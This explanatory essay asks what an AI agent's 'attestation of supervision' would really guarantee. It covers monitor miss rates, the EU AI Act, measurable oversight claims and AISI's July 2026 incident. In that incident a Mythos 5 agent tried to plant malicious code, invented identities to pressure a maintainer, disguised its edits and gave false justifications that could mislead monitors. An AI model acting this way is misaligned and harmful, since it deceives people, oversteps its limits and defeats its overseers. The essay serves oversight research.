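| Real dangerous actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, the system holds up far fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. If the same rates applied to a purchasing agent that places 1,440 good orders a day, the fast filter would hold up about 122 of them and the full system about six. Most buyers would choose the full system, though "O checks every order" would be true of both.

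In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. The program could make the same mistake if a purchasing agent told to "restock valves" ordered ten years' supply.

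The miss rate was 17% for the 52 real actions, three times the rate for invented ones. Because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. In a later outside test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the program. In another, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded while auto mode was on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so much of that result is due to the models themselves. Since the miss rate depends on the actions tested, a supplier that reads "O detects 94% of dangerous actions" has to ask which actions the figure covers.

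The figure also depends on the agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that newer AI systems are generally harder to monitor.

Some faults don't appear in the agent's records. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers two runs of a system that leave identical records, although the system kept to its goal in only one of them. The paper proves that a program that reads only those records must give the same verdict on both runs, and so must be wrong about one. Adding more programs that read the same records doesn't help. To judge whether the buyer needs 400 valves, for example, O would also have to see the stock list.

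### The July 2026 test

AISI is a British government body that tests AI models before and after their release. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. AISI connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

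In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left instructions on GitHub that other agents in the exercise later found and used.

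The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI partly blames its own set-up. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise legitimately. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

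Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same conditions and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The company's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about testing such agents safely. By October the company judged its own model more harshly, finding severe overreach and dishonesty, as Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports.

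*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such false justifications could make monitoring harder, because an overseer who reads the agent's reasoning finds an innocent explanation.

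### What an attestation would have stated in July

If the open-source project had required every AI contributor to present an attestation of supervision, and AISI had signed one for this agent, it would have stated that AISI watches the agent, that a person approves the agent's important actions, and that AISI can stop the agent.

The first claim would have been true in a weak sense. AISI's security team monitored its network, and on the morning of 28 July this flagged data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to track the agents' actions in real time. The maintainer would have assumed that someone at AISI would notice an agent inventing people.

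The claim about approval would have been false, because the agents worked through many steps on their own. A slightly vaguer claim, such as "people at AISI authorised this agent's internet access", would have been true, but a busy maintainer could easily have taken it to mean that somebody had looked at the code. The maintainer himself was the only person known to have made a decision about the malicious code.

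AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. That is a good result, but it leaves out the time before the alert. If a purchasing agent that places one order a minute went wrong for three days before anyone noticed, it would place 4,320 orders in that time and another 60 in the hour it took to stop it. An attestation that "O can stop this agent within an hour" would be accurate, but it would cover only about 1% of those orders.

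The agent would probably not have shown the attestation anyway, because it was pretending to be several people. An attestation protects only those who refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one, and open-source projects normally accept code from strangers.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It has since restricted internet access, changed how it designs tests and started monitoring them while they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The claim "AISI watches its agents" was arguably true in both July and October, but it described much more supervision in October.

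In its own tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. An engineer could have signed a statement in good faith that the agent had no internet access. Unlike a claim that someone watches the agent, that statement is easy to check by trying to load a web page from the agent's machine.

### Article 14 and the unfinished standard

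Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article sets no time limit for stopping a system and no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch.

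Most purchasing agents would not be covered, because the Act's high-risk category is limited to safety-related products and eight listed areas of use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common types of agent by the rules that apply to them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices usually isn't, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The valve buyer could therefore truthfully state that its agent "complies with the AI Act's rules on human oversight" because those rules impose no requirements on it.

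For high-risk systems, European standards bodies are supposed to turn the article into requirements that companies can follow and inspectors can check. Their draft, prEN 18229-1, covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 it was still confidential and had not reached the public comment stage, so outsiders couldn't know whether it would include anything as concrete as a maximum time for stopping a system. The standards bodies aimed to finish it in the last quarter of the year. Nannini and colleagues add that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

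Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the deadline for the duties on high-risk systems has also moved, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, which companies buy so that people don't have to be involved.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, offer a more practical test, drawn from a workshop of 30 experts. An overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. O would need a working stop button, a view of the orders before they go out, a contract that lets it halt the buyer's purchasing without asking first, and someone to call at any hour. An auditor could check each of these in an afternoon, but even if O had all four, the supplier still wouldn't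 know how well O does the job.

### Four claims that could be measured

Companies and researchers publish little that would help others judge how well AI agents are supervised. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. They found that 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions. Only six clearly described the points at which somebody can step in, and four showed that whoever checks the work is independent of the agent. Undisclosed safeguards may exist, but a supplier can't rely on safeguards it doesn't know about.

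**Time to stop.** An auditor could tell O, at a random moment and without warning, to stop the agent, then measure the time until the agent's last order goes out. The measurement has to cover queued orders and sub-agents, because O could otherwise stop the clock as soon as the main program halts. A payment network could confirm the result from its own records. O might also arrange for drills to take place on Tuesday mornings, when its engineers are at their desks, or report an average that hides one very slow night. Even honest testing needs many drills, because an overseer that fails one stop in five has a 7% chance (0.8^12) of passing twelve monthly drills in a row. The auditor could also plant a fault and measure the time until the agent halts. That would include the time O takes to notice the fault, which was the larger part in AISI's case.

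**Share of actions reviewed.** O can count the actions it has reviewed, but only the buyer knows the total. The buyer's bank could supply an independent count of payments. The percentage is also easy to inflate. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 100 of them are orders, O can review 99% of the actions without reviewing any orders. The claim should give the share of orders reviewed, weighted by value, and count only reviews that O finished before the order went out.

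If O reviews orders in batches, the size of the batch matters. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives a formula for this. Suppose each order is correct with a probability of at least p, provided that all the earlier ones were. A run of L orders is then entirely correct with a probability of at least p^L. To keep that above a target τ, O can let through at most

L* = ln τ / ln p

orders between checks, rounded down. With p = 99.9% and τ = 99%, the answer is ten. O would have to check an agent that places one order a minute every ten minutes, and a review the next morning would come about a thousand orders too late. The formula requires a tested value of p, which a new agent doesn't have.

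An outside tester could measure O's detection rate by slipping bad orders into the stream and counting how many O stops. The buyer's manager could face the same test, as Anthropic's paid testers did, provided the tester cancels any bad order she approves. O could game the result by tuning its software to known cases, so the tester has to keep some secret, as Apollo Research did with part of its attacks. O could also raise its rate by choosing easy cases or blocking nearly every order, so the rate means little without a description of the cases and the share of good orders that O held up. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, so even careful testers have little experience to go on.

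The **date of the last drill** is the easiest claim to make, and any issuer or auditor could publish it in a log. But O could repeat a failed drill until it passes and publish only the last date. To prevent this, the auditor could log a hash of each planned drill in advance and reveal the plan and the result within a week. A hash without a result would look suspicious. The date of the last change to the agent should appear next to the drill date.

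Put together, the claims might look like this, with invented figures:

```
stop order to last purchase: median 4 min, longest 52 min (12 drills)
orders checked before release: 43,200 of 43,200 (bank's count)
planted bad orders stopped: 171 of 200
good orders held up: 0.5%
last drill: 14 Nov 2026 failed, 16 Nov 2026 passed
agent's AI model last changed: 20 Nov 2026
```

A careful supplier would notice that O once took 52 minutes and that nobody has held a drill since the buyer changed the model. The statement "O supervises this agent" would include neither fact.

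### A name to call

These measurements cost money, and a small buyer might reasonably ask why a plain statement such as "O supervises this agent" isn't enough. That statement names a company that the supplier can phone, complain to and perhaps sue. The July test gives this argument some support. If the agent's accounts had carried AISI's name and phone number, the people the agent approached could have reported it immediately, possibly before AISI's own alarm went off. Instead, AISI had to contact them afterwards.

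The supplier already knows the buyer's name from the order, though, and companies can't easily blame their software. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for wrong information it had given a passenger. Knowing O's name as well helps the supplier only if O owes it something. If the buyer goes bankrupt before paying $48,000 for the valves, and O's contract promises compensation only to the buyer, the supplier gets nothing from O. TRUSTe's terms likewise forbade visitors to rely on its seal. Shi and DiFranzo found that only one of 63 documents clearly described how someone affected by an agent's action could challenge it.

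Naming a supervisor can also make people less careful. The maintainer who refused the malicious code had no attestation to reassure him. If a supplier relies on "supervised by O" and skips a phone call it would otherwise have made to a new customer, it may end up worse off.

O could avoid both problems by promising less about supervision and more about what happens when it fails. O could list a phone number where it answers questions about the agent day and night, and promise to pay the supplier up to $50,000 for any order that O should have stopped under the buyer's written rules. This wouldn't show how closely O watches the agent, but the supplier could call before shipping the valves, and the possible payment would give O a reason to watch.
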